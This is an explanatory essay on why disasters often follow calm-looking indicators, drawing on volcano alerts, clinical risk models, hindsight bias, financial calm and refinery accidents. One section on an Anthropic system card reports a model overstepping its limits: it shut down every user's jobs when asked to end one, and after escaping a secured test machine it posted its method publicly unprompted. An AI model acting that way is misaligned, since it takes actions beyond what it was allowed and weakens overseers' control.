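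Japan's alert scale made the readings look calmer than they were. Takagi and Yamasato explain in *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities* that the agency moves to level 2 only when it judges that an eruption may be coming, and that it does not subdivide level 1. But at some volcanoes in the Philippines, officials can go up one level for unrest they do not expect to end in an eruption. Ontake might have been rated amber on a scale like that.

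Hindsight makes the signs look clearer too. The US National Academies list Ontake as an eruption with no recognised warning and note that later analysis found subtle anomalies, some of which took slow laboratory work to detect. Victims' families sued over officials' failure to raise the alert level. Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths* reports that in October 2024 the court dismissed their claim and overturned an earlier finding that officials had breached their duty of care.

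Ontake is a weak example of regression in the tails, however, because the eruption was small. It killed so many people because it happened at midday on an autumn Saturday, when the summit was crowded. Steam-driven eruptions like this one often give little warning, so the correlation between readings and outcomes was probably low.

Readings at Whakaari (White Island) in New Zealand were moderate before the eruption of 9 December 2019, which killed 22 tourists and guides. Three weeks earlier, scientists had raised the alert level to 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. A week before the eruption, they estimated an 8% to 14% chance of one in the next four weeks. The long-run average was around 5%, though that figure also includes some smaller eruptions.

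But 2 was the highest level Whakaari could have reached before erupting, since levels 3 to 5 describe eruptions already in progress. The Business Standard's *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts* points out that the scale describes what a volcano is doing now, although people may take it for a prediction. Regular tours continued at level 2, and a lawyer for survivors and bereaved families asked the inquest whether that was ever appropriate (RNZ, 2025). In September 2026 a former tour operator told the inquest that, with hindsight, his company had been wrong to rely so heavily on the alert levels (Tourism Ticker).

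We can't estimate a proportion from two famous cases. Takagi and Yamasato cite an international review of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013, which sorted them by what had happened to the alert level in the 30 days before each eruption.

| Alert level before the eruption | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not raised until after the eruption began, if at all | 151 | 78% |
| Raised, then lowered again | 5 | 3% |
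| Raised, but not to a high level | 28 | 14% |
| Raised in steps to a high level | 10 | 5% |

Most eruptions therefore followed an ordinary reading, and the rest followed middling readings almost three times as often as alarming ones. This supports the claim about ordinary-looking indicators more strongly than the avalanche records do.

Other findings in the review suggest that much of the pattern comes from weak indicators. Observatories with one or two seismometers near the volcano had raised the alert level before 14% of eruptions, while those with three or four, along with other instruments, had done so before 43%. We would expect this if better instruments increase r. The alert level had also reached a suitably high value before 12% of medium-sized eruptions, compared with 3% of small ones. This fits the formula too, because the average reading, r × y, rises with the size of the outcome,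 even though the gap between them widens. One exception is Calbuco in Chile, which had been quiet since 1972 and erupted violently in 2015 without a usable warning.

An alert level is also a decision by officials, who may hesitate to raise it for fear of a false alarm. So a low level does not prove that the instrument readings were normal.

In Japan, where the agency is more willing to issue warnings, Takagi and Yamasato counted 69 periods of unrest from December 2007 to March 2025, at 18 of the 49 volcanoes with alert levels. Fourteen eruptions came after a warning and ten came without one, so 42% of the eruptions followed an ordinary reading. The other 45 warnings had no eruption after them. Warnings were still informative, because about one in four preceded an eruption, while most of the volcanoes had neither a warning nor an eruption during the whole period.

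False alarms result partly from how the agency sets its thresholds. If three past eruptions at a volcano followed days with 60, 70 and 30 earthquakes, the agency sets the threshold at 30 so that it would give warning of a repeat of any of them. A day with 40 earthquakes and no eruption then becomes a false alarm. Lowering a threshold to the middling range is the natural response to regression in the tails, but it produces more false alarms.

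Sometimes the warning is a fall in the reading. Asamayama, another Japanese volcano, erupted twice in August 2019 without its usual signs. Takagi and Yamasato later found that one type of earthquake had dropped from about 30 a day to six or fewer in the days before the first eruption, while a higher-frequency type became more common. They think the conduit had become blocked and pressure was building behind the plug. The agency has since added this pattern to its criteria, which would have given 75 hours' notice of the first eruption. However, the cut-offs were chosen by trial and error to fit those same two eruptions, so the new rule still needs to be tested on others.

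### Extremes that announce themselves

Sornette argues that some extreme events, which he calls "dragon-kings", lie far beyond the power law that fits the rest. In his view, they are not just ordinary events that grew, because they need an extra mechanism, usually a self-amplifying feedback, which may leave traces before the event. He grants that if event sizes follow a power law, a great earthquake starts like a small one and differs only in that it keeps growing.

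Some of Sornette's evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers gave rats a drug that strengthens the coupling between brain cells. Nine rats on a low dose had seizures whose energies followed a power law. Nineteen rats on the highest dose they could tolerate also had an excess of very large seizures, which clustered around a typical size. Sornette concludes that strong coupling between similar parts produces dragon-kings, while weak coupling or very varied parts produce a power law with no special warning before the largest events.

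Sornette's best case for prediction is rocket fuel tanks. As engineers increase the pressure on a tank made of carbon composite, tiny cracks give off accelerating bursts of sound, which the engineers can use to estimate when the tank will fail. Sornette reports that the European aerospace industry uses this method routinely. His evidence from finance is less direct. About 99% of the falls in major markets that he and a colleague examined fitted one distribution, and two thirds of the outliers were crashes that followed large bubbles. This doesn't show how often large bubbles end in crashes, because it leaves out the bubbles that deflated gently. For earthquakes, he acknowledges that the outliers may be an artefact of how researchers draw the boundaries around a fault.

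Researchers who study early warning signals look for more general signs of approaching change. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point, which ecologists call critical slowing down. In the simplest model, each day's deviation from normal is *a* times the previous day's deviation, plus a random shock. The variance of the deviations is then proportional to 1/(1 − *a*²). As recovery slows and *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance nearly quadruples, and it increases nearly tenfold again by 0.99, even if the shocks stay the same size. Successive readings also become more alike. An operator who watched only the average could miss these changes, because the average may stay the same.

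Ecologists tested the idea in a Michigan lake by gradually adding largemouth bass until the food web changed. The warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete, and did not appear in a similar lake that the ecologists left alone. The method requires frequent measurements, a system that approaches its tipping point slowly, and a tipping point of the right type. If a large shock pushes a system past a tipping point it was not yet near, there may be no slowing to detect beforehand.

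*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies a tipping-point model to AI. In the model, harm is zero while some parameter, perhaps computing power or autonomy, stays below a critical value, and can jump once the parameter passes it. A reading taken just before the jump would therefore hardly differ from a safe one. This is a toy model with no data. Its conclusion that the harm has a heavy tail depends on further assumptions about how harm grows past the critical value, and the proof does not apply those assumptions consistently. The paper suggests finding such parameters and keeping them well below their critical values, which would be sensible even if the tail were light, but nobody has yet identified such a parameter.

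The optimistic picture therefore applies best where a single measurable process drives a system slowly towards failure, as when pressure rises in a fuel tank. Regression in the tails is a better guide where the indicator captures only part of the cause, and normal accident theory is a better guide where many minor faults combine. Even a correct warning can understate what follows. According to the National Academies, months of unusual activity at Villarrica in Chile led the authorities to raise the alert in steps and keep tourists away before the 2015 eruption, but nobody anticipated how violent it would be.

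Early warning signals require a long, steady record, which AI systems rarely provide. A lake remains the same system for years, but a developer may replace a model within months and change its tools and permissions before then. A shift in the variance of an AI system's behaviour could therefore mean that a tipping point is near, or only that the developer has changed the system.

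## How responses to alarm and to calm change the record

The calculations so far have assumed that nobody reacts to a reading, but people usually do, which is why they watch indicators. When a reading turns red, they stop work, close a summit or move a patient to intensive care. When it stays green for years, they may borrow more money or spend less on safety. These reactions change how many disasters follow red and green readings.

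### Prevented disasters

In the invented system with green, amber and red weeks, the 100 red weeks would produce ten disasters if nobody responded. Suppose operators respond to every red reading and avert 90% of those disasters.

| Reading | Weeks | Disasters without a response | Disasters with a response to red | Observed rate | Share of disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 9,000 | 9 | 9 | 0.1% | 32% |
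| Amber | 900 | 18 | 18 | 2% | 64% |
| Red | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1% | 4% |
| All | 10,000 | 37 | 28 | 0.28% | 100% |

Anyone who looks only at what happened will conclude that an amber week is twice as dangerous as a red one. If the organisation then stops responding to red weeks, the nine disasters that its responses had been preventing will occur.

In general,

observed rate = underlying rate × (1 − c × e)

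where c is the fraction of occasions that get a response and e is the fraction of disasters that a response averts. Here red drops below amber once c × e exceeds 80%. A response that averts 95% of disasters would not be enough if the operators managed it in only four red weeks out of five, because the observed rate would then be 2.4%.

The 1% figure is correct for red weeks in which somebody responds, but it understates the danger of the conditions that turned the reading red. Those conditions are as dangerous as ever, so the reversal is only apparent.

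The response does raise the share of disasters that follow a green or amber reading, from 73% to 96%. An organisation with an excellent warning system may therefore find that nearly all its disasters came without a red warning. An organisation with a useless indicator would find much the same, since red weeks are 1% of all weeks and would have 1% of the disasters, so we can't tell the two apart from the shares alone.

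### How treatment hides risk in medicine

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the others at home. One of their systems learned that a history of asthma lowered the risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this pattern was really in the data, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the pattern would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had made them appear low-risk.

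The most accurate system was a neural network, which had presumably learned the same rule. The researchers decided not to use it because they could not inspect it for other such mistakes. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model whose workings they could read on 9,847 of the patients' records, and the asthma effect appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed protective, and Caruana's team suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care.

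Simulations can show how large the distortion is, because what would have happened without treatment is known. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, built a risk model from 1,000 simulated untreated patients, then tested it on another 1,000. Half of the second group received a treatment that halved the odds of the bad outcome, and riskier patients were more likely to get it. The number of bad outcomes was only 76% of the number predicted, although the model's predictions of untreated risk were right. When three quarters of the patients received a treatment that cut the odds by 70%, the figure fell to 49%.

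The model also seemed worse at ranking patients. If nobody had received treatment, then in a pair of patients where only one had the bad outcome, the model would have given that patient the higher risk 67% of the time. This fell to 63% in the main scenario and to 59% in the two worst scenarios.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that the more harm a model's alerts prevent, the less accurate the model appears. A hospital could therefore abandon a model because its alerts work. In their simulations, once the alerts had raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed proportion of alerts that were correct was off by about 65%, and the observed proportion of bad outcomes that the model caught was off by about 40%.

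### Recovering the hidden risk

The simplest correction is to drop the treated patients and look at the rest. This works if doctors choose whom to treat at random, which they rarely do. Otherwise, the remaining patients are mostly low-risk.

A better method gives each untreated patient a weight of 1/(1 − p), where p is the chance that a patient like that would have received treatment. If doctors treat nine out of ten patients of a certain kind, the one they leave untreated counts ten times. This works only if some patients go untreated and the records contain whatever the doctors based their decisions on. When Pajouheshnia and colleagues simulated a rule that gave treatment to nearly everyone above a fixed level of risk, weighting estimated the model's ranking ability worse than any other method they tried. When they left a strong cause of the outcome out of the records, weighting did worse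 than ignoring treatment altogether, with bad outcomes appearing 38% as common as predicted instead of 76%.

Fixed cut-offs are common, and they are a serious obstacle to weighting. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) give the example of hospitals that offer extra support to every discharged patient who scores above 10 on a readmission index. This leaves no untreated patients above the line to weight. The red weeks in the worked example have the same problem. Chen and colleagues suggest pausing the intervention or running a trial that assigns it at random. They contribute a way to use the data from both halves of such a trial, since analysts usually discard the treated half.

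Withholding warnings at random measures the underlying risk directly, but it is hard to defend once doctors have come to rely on the warnings. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the response prevented and adding them to the number that occurred. In their example, one disaster happened in 100 red weeks and the response averted an estimated nine, so the underlying rate is 10%. This result depends heavily on the estimate of effectiveness. If the response averts only half of would-be disasters, the underlying rate is 2%, and red weeks are no more dangerous than amber ones.

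A fixed cut-off offers one way to estimate how effective a response is. Patients who score just above the cut-off closely resemble those just below it, except that they receive the treatment, so an analyst can compare the two groups. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this approach to risk models that change over time. The comparison works only if doctors cannot push a patient's score across the cut-off. It also measures the effect only near the cut-off, and a response that works in a borderline case might fail in an extreme one.

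Developers who ignore the problem can build it into their next model, because they generally retrain on recent data. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes how those data already include the effects of the old score. In the worked example, a model retrained on the observed rates would rate the red weeks amber. Operators would stop responding to them, the disasters would return, and later retraining would make the weeks red again.

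Responses to an alarm can also raise the observed rate of disaster. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) warns that a prediction used to make decisions can help bring about the outcome it predicts. For example, if doctors withhold an aggressive treatment from patients with poor predicted survival, more of those patients will die and the model will look accurate. Similarly, a public warning about a weak bank can start a run that ruins it. A close match between alarms and disasters therefore doesn't prove that the alarms were right.

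For AI, the strongest response to a red rating is to withhold the model. If a developer does this every time, any disaster it records from public use will involve a model it rated green or yellow. That record would look the same whether the red models were extremely dangerous or the ratings meant nothing.

### Records that contain only accidents

Investigators write reports about accidents but seldom about uneventful weeks. If the operators never respond, the worked example produces 37 reports, of which nine describe green weeks, 18 amber and ten red. Two very different histories could produce these same reports.

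| Reading | Accident reports | Weeks, history A | Rate, history A | Weeks, history B | Rate, history B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 9 | 9,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 1% |
| Amber | 18 | 900 | 2% | 9,000 | 0.2% |
| Red | 10 | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |

An amber week is 20 times as dangerous as a green one in history A, and a fifth as dangerous in history B. The reports are identical, so nobody could tell the histories apart by reading them more carefully.

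The same goes for the small faults that investigators often find. Suppose 30 of the 37 reports mention overdue maintenance, but some maintenance was also overdue in four out of five uneventful weeks. Overdue maintenance would then have no value as a warning.

The organisation can fix this without writing a report on every quiet week. It can compare the accidents with a random sample of quiet weeks, just as epidemiologists often compare people who have a disease with a sample of people who do not. A sample of 370 quiet weeks from history A would contain about 334 green weeks, 33 amber and three red. Amber weeks are twice as common as green ones among the accidents but only a tenth as common in the sample, so they must be about 20 times as dangerous. The figure for red would be rough, because the sample would contain only about three red weeks.

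Techel and colleagues used much the same method to compare avalanche accidents with trip reports that skiers had posted online. A company that runs AI agents could keep a random sample of uneventful runs and record the same indicators for them as for the runs that went wrong.

### What hindsight adds

An investigator also knows the outcome, which changes how the earlier signs look. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in experiments he published in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003). He gave students at two Israeli universities short accounts of real events, each with four possible outcomes. One account described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students did not learn the outcome. Fischhoff told each of the others that a particular one had happened, which was false in most cases.

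Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those who believed the British had won judged from the same account that the chance had been 57.2%. Across the four events, hearing that an outcome had happened raised students' estimates of its chance in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Students' beliefs about who had won also changed which facts seemed important to them. One sentence in the account said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students rated its relevance at 5.8 if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. A fact can look like an obvious warning just because it fits the outcome.

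People can reasonably learn something from an outcome, but when Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they did not know it, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. When students tried to guess the answers of others who did not know the outcome, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. An investigator who tries to judge fairly what the operators could have known may therefore fail without noticing.

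FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat these particular experiments. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and the other two failed.

If the effect is real, it makes disasters seem to have followed clearer warnings than they did, so retrospective reports will tend to understate the share that followed ordinary-looking readings. In Fischhoff's experiments, people who were told that an outcome had happened gave it, on average, nearly twice the odds that others did, which would turn the 2% risk of an amber week into about 4%. The proportional effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely, but he tested none with a starting estimate below 6%, so we don't know how large it gets for rare disasters. The safest evidence is a colour or alert level recorded before the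 event, such as the "Normal" level at Mount Ontake.

Fischhoff thought hindsight also leads organisations to learn the wrong lesson. If the signs seem obvious afterwards, managers will blame whoever was on duty and see no need to improve the instruments. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he adds that people who underestimate how much they have to learn may find little surprising in the past and then be surprised often in the future.

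### Calm that invites risk

Prevented disasters and missing records make a calm reading look more dangerous than an alarming one without changing the actual danger. But a calm reading can actually become the more dangerous of the two if people respond to it by taking larger risks.

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the economist Hyman Minsky. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) distinguishes three kinds of borrower. "Hedge" borrowers can pay both the interest and the original loan out of their income. "Speculative" borrowers can pay the interest but have to take out a new loan when the old one falls due. "Ponzi" borrowers cannot cover even the interest, and have to sell assets or borrow more. Minsky argued that long periods of prosperity shift economies from hedge finance towards the other two, which makes the system fragile without any outside shock.

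Suppose a bank holds assets worth 100 and has 10 of its own capital. It fails if the assets lose more than 10% of their value. After years of calm, it borrows more and now holds assets worth 200 against the same 10, so a loss of just over 5% is enough. Losses of that size are more common, so the bank is more likely to fail even though the market looks as quiet as before.

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from history*, tested the idea on data from 60 countries covering up to 211 years. Their indicator was volatility, or how much share prices fluctuate. The level of volatility did not predict banking crises, but long periods of unusually low volatility did. This held both in the data they used to fit their model and in data they had kept back to test it. They also found that credit and bank borrowing grew excessively after low volatility, as we would expect from Minsky's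 argument.

In an earlier version of the paper, Danielsson and colleagues (2016) found that stock market crises became more likely after either unusually high or unusually low volatility. This helps explain why the level of volatility is such a poor guide. If both extremes are dangerous, an analyst who looks for risk to rise steadily with volatility may find nothing. They also found that low volatility had a stronger effect where financial markets were more prominent and less regulated, which makes sense if the danger comes from investors' freedom to take on more risk.

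These historical patterns could have another cause, however. Low interest rates, for example, might both calm markets and encourage borrowing. Calm would then predict crises without causing them. A forecaster could still use calm as a warning sign, but a regulator would be wrong to make markets more turbulent to discourage borrowing.

The timing of a measurement also matters. Danielsson and colleagues found the danger in prolonged calm, so a single quiet week means little. Share prices usually swing more once a crisis is under way, so an analyst who checks volatility the day before a bank collapses may find it alarming, while another who looks back three years may find it ordinary. Both could be correct and still disagree about whether the crisis followed alarm or calm.

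When an indicator is good, calm readings become more dangerous than alarming ones only if people respond to calm by taking much more risk. In the worked example, people would have to take more than 20 times as much risk in green weeks before those weeks became more dangerous than amber ones. The Swiss avalanche studies suggest that skiers' behaviour changes far less than that. Skiers had usually seen the forecast and could choose bolder routes on safer days, so the measured risk already included their choices, yet it still tripled between "moderate" and "considerable". A reversal is more plausible in finance, where a bank can double its borrowing.

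Calm raises the accident rate per person only if it makes each person bolder. If it only brings more people out, there will be more accidents, but that rate will stay the same.

### Good alignment scores and greater risk

Something similar can happen when people trust an AI model because it behaves well. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reported the company's tests of the model, described it as the best aligned model Anthropic had released, by a significant margin and on nearly every dimension the company could measure. Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour and aims match what its developers intended. Yet the system card also stated that the model probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any that Anthropic had released.

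Anthropic explained this with an analogy to mountain guides. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places, so the added danger can outweigh the extra care.

The system card gives three reasons why greater capability raises the risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. It often solves problems in ways that users find harder to follow, so they are less likely to notice something wrong. It can also work usefully with more autonomy and more powerful tools, which gives users a reason to supervise it less.

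Only the last of these resembles Minsky's argument, and even there the cause is partly the model's skill. But Anthropic also reported that its staff had seen unprecedented reliability and alignment in the model and had "accordingly" come to use it quite broadly, often with more powerful tools than earlier models had and with less frequent checks. In that case, good behaviour led directly to greater risk-taking.

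A simplified calculation shows how the total can rise:

risk per task = chance of misbehaviour × chance that nobody stops it × chance that it then causes a disaster

Suppose a new model misbehaves a fifth as often as the old one. Because people check its work less, the chance that nobody stops a given instance of misbehaviour rises from 10% to 50%. The new model also has better tools and greater skill, so misbehaviour that nobody stops is three times as likely to end in disaster. The risk of disaster per task is then 1/5 × 5 × 3 = 3 times what it was. These figures are invented, and Anthropic did not publish such an estimate.

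Anthropic did publish a list of incidents. It counted a few dozen significant ones during its internal use of the model, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down every user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, testers asked it to escape from a secured computer and send a researcher a message. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

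These early versions were already less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic stated that all versions of Mythos Preview seemed to pose less risk than Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated a model's tendencies and decisions. It also admitted that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them internally.

This is good evidence that the model with the best alignment score can also pose the highest risk. It is weaker evidence that trust was the cause, because Anthropic's risk report described the new model as both significantly more capable than any earlier one and used more autonomously. Separating the two causes would require comparing models of equal capability whose users trusted them to different degrees, or giving one model to different teams with different permissions. If two models had the same abilities,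 permissions and supervision, we would still expect the one with the better alignment score to be safer.

Anthropic judged the risk manageable and shared the model with a limited group of customers. It urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that was hard to reverse. This advice is about what the model is permitted to do, which customers can change immediately, whatever its alignment score.

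Good test scores since then have not settled how risky the models are. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, a later model, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of behaviour but better than nearly all the company's other models. In the system card for the next two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

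## When the indicator tracks a different danger

An indicator can also look normal before a disaster because it measures a different danger. The injury rate at an oil refinery, for example, mostly counts falls, cuts and strains, so even an accurate rate can be almost useless for predicting an explosion.

If an indicator is unrelated to a disaster, each reading's share of disasters equals its share of all readings. In the worked example, green weeks would then precede 90% of the disasters instead of 24%. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the extra weeks flagged would be no more likely than any other week to precede a disaster.

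### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, describes how workers restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any. The tower overflowed and liquid shot out of a vent stack. Its vapour ignited, probably when a diesel truck idling nearby backfired. Everyone who died was a contractor working in or near temporary trailers.

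Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the control system showed 7.9 feet of liquid in the tower, but the real level was 158 feet. The refinery's injury rate was a different problem, because the investigators did not fault its accuracy. In July 2004, the site's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to BP's head of refining. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 "may be the best ever". According to *Chemical Safety Board findings vs. OSHA's emphasis on the numbers*, an article in the safety trade magazine ISHN, contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating their injury record when the unit exploded.

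The rate was the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year, so a leak that hurt nobody did not affect it. BP counted a death as one injury, so the three deaths at the site in 2004 added no more to the total than three workers with broken fingers would have.

Engineers use "process safety" to mean preventing leaks, fires, explosions and similar failures of the plant itself, and "personal safety" to mean protecting people from accidents such as slips and falls. Texas City had process-safety figures too, and they were getting worse. Leaks from pipes and vessels rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. By the end of 2004, the site had completed only a third of the actions required by its own process-safety investigations. The completion rate for all process-safety actions had fallen from 95% in 2002 to 79%, against a target of 90%. The manager responsible thought the rate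 had dropped because BP had removed it from the bonus formula in 2003.

BP's managers had a fairly ordinary reason to prefer the injury rate. A large site has enough minor injuries to show a trend within a year, while a major explosion may not happen for decades. But a number that changes often enough to manage is not necessarily connected to the event managers most want to prevent. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. It found significant weaknesses in process-safety culture at all five of BP's American refineries.

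Texas City is therefore a poor example of an unforeseeable disaster, because it followed an ordinary reading on one indicator and alarming readings on several others. The number of leaks was rising, and the site's own safety plan for 2005 warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig run by the contractor Transocean. The explosion killed 11 people. The Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) notes that visiting executives had toured the rig to help celebrate its excellent injury rate. Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012) reports that BP was also a finalist for a safety award from the federal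 agency that regulated offshore drilling.

BP's managers in the Gulf received a regular summary of safety indicators. These are some of the entries for 2009:

| Measure | BP staff | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 | 0 |
| Frequency of injuries that caused days off work | 0 | 0.1 |
| Frequency of recordable injuries | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Loss-of-containment incidents | 26 | 2 |
| Flammable gas releases | 11 | 0 |
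| Overdue inspections and tests | No figure | No figure |
| Major accident risk assessments completed | No figure | No figure |
| Actions closed after those assessments | No figure | No figure |

The three empty rows at the bottom could have shown whether BP was maintaining its defences against a major accident. The summary also had no row for well kicks, which happen when oil, gas or water pushes into a well during drilling. A kick can turn into a blowout if the crew do not control it. Several of the Transocean rigs working for BP had experienced kicks, and Deepwater Horizon itself had a well control incident on 8 March, six weeks before the disaster.

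Transocean had similar gaps. It based the safety part of senior managers' bonuses on recordable injuries, the potential severity of incidents, and heavy objects dropped from a height. Safety made up 20% of the bonus and financial performance 70%. A 2004 Transocean assessment of major hazards on the rig produced 27 recommendations. According to Insurance Journal, almost all concerned personal safety, and none dealt with blowouts or gas entering the pipe between the well and the rig.

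The company's president saw part of the problem in September 2009, when he wrote to senior managers that he was "not convinced at all" that they had the right leading indicators, meaning measures that give warning before an accident. He said the ones they had merely counted different kinds of incident.

The celebration on the rig was for the rig's own injury record. Across Transocean as a whole, four people had died in the first ten months of 2009, and the company was missing all its main targets for personal safety. Fewer injuries such as falls and cuts gave no reason to expect fewer blowouts, but BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, later told employees that injuries and deaths had been falling and that the accident was "a terrible exception to that trend".

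### One green indicator among many

The Chemical Safety Board lists other sites with good injury records and serious accidents. A Phillips chemical plant in Texas had run for several million working hours without an injury that kept anyone off work, before explosions there killed 23 people in 1989. In 2010 the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award a few weeks before an explosion killed seven people there.

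These cases prove that major accidents can happen where injury rates are low. Because the cases are all accidents, they cannot show whether a low injury rate makes a major accident less likely.

Another difficulty with stories like these is that after almost any accident, an investigator can find an indicator that looked fine, and usually another that did not. Suppose a plant has ten independent indicators and each is green 90% of the time. At least one will be green in practically every week, but all ten will be green in only 35% of weeks, leaving at least one warning in the other 65%. To test whether disasters follow ordinary readings, one has to choose the indicator before knowing about the disaster. The injury rate meets this requirement better than most, because BP and Transocean had already based bonuses and celebrations on it.

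### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that minor injuries give warning of major ones has a long history. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Nobody can check his estimate, because the original records have not survived.

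The triangle combines the claim that the ratio between minor and major injuries is roughly stable with the claim that the same failings cause both, and that luck largely determines how badly someone is hurt. Managers who hope to prevent deaths by preventing sprains need the second claim to be true. A stable ratio isn't enough, because two unrelated kinds of accident can occur in a steady proportion for years.

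Minor accidents can become less frequent while the risk of disaster rises. In an invented example, a plant has 100 minor accidents a year. Of these, 95 are slips and falls, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a disaster, and five are chemical leaks, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The plant can expect about 0.06 disasters a year, and the leaks account for 84% of that risk. If a campaign halves the slips and falls, minor accidents drop by almost half, but the risk of disaster falls by only 8%. If the number of leaks also doubles that year, minor accidents still drop by more than 40%, but the risk of disaster rises by about 76%.

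### Do minor and fatal accidents rise and fall together?

*Accidents and fatal accidents*, by Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen (1998), compared fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction from 1977 to 1991. The correlation between them was about −0.82, so deaths tended to be more frequent in years when non-fatal accidents were less frequent. If the two kinds of accident had common causes, years with more non-fatal accidents should have had more deaths.

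That figure is striking, but it covers only 15 years. Any two quantities that drift in opposite directions over such a short period will be strongly negatively correlated, whatever the cause. Reporting may also have changed. A death is almost impossible to hide, but a worker with a sprained wrist may not report it if jobs are scarce or the employer rewards a clean record. Deepwater Horizon had a similar problem with the safety observation cards that Transocean required everyone to submit each day. The Chemical Safety Board found that some of the crew were reluctant to write honest ones for fear that somebody would be punished.

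Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) compared airlines instead of years in *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*. For large American jet carriers in the 1990s, they correlated passengers' risk of dying with the frequency of several kinds of non-fatal event. The correlations were all negative, from near zero to about −0.3, so passengers on airlines with more incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of dying.

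Fatal crashes at these airlines were so rare that one more or one fewer could change an airline's position completely. The study is therefore not good evidence that incidents protect anyone, but it does give reason to doubt that passengers could have chosen a safer airline by comparing incident counts. Here too, an airline whose staff report problems freely may have a long list of incidents because it is well run.

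Some good evidence also supports the triangle. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that sites with more low-severity injuries were more likely to have a death later. They followed individual sites, had far more data than the Finnish study, and asked the question a site manager would want answered. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) also found that minor and serious incidents on British railways had broadly similar causes.

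Defenders can add that Heinrich was comparing accidents of the same kind, and that critics have tested something he did not propose. A stumble on a high scaffold probably has causes in common with a fatal fall from it, but a stumble in a refinery car park probably has none in common with an explosion in a distillation tower. On this reading, the mining results and the refinery disasters are compatible, because many deaths in mines involve vehicles, machinery and falling rock, which also cause many lesser injuries.

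The oil industry has ended up close to this position. The Chemical Safety Board describes a pyramid of process-safety indicators, adopted by two industry bodies, with serious releases at the top and lesser failures of the same defences below. This is still a triangle, but every level concerns the same danger. The board had earlier recommended measures such as whether inspections happen on time. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports that the board counts developing and tracking safety indicators among the industry's significant advances since 2005.

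### Davis-Besse

An organisation can choose indicators for the right kind of danger and still miss the particular way that danger develops. In 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced a system that rates reactors green, white, yellow or red. Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, had green performance indicators, and the commission regarded it as a good performer.

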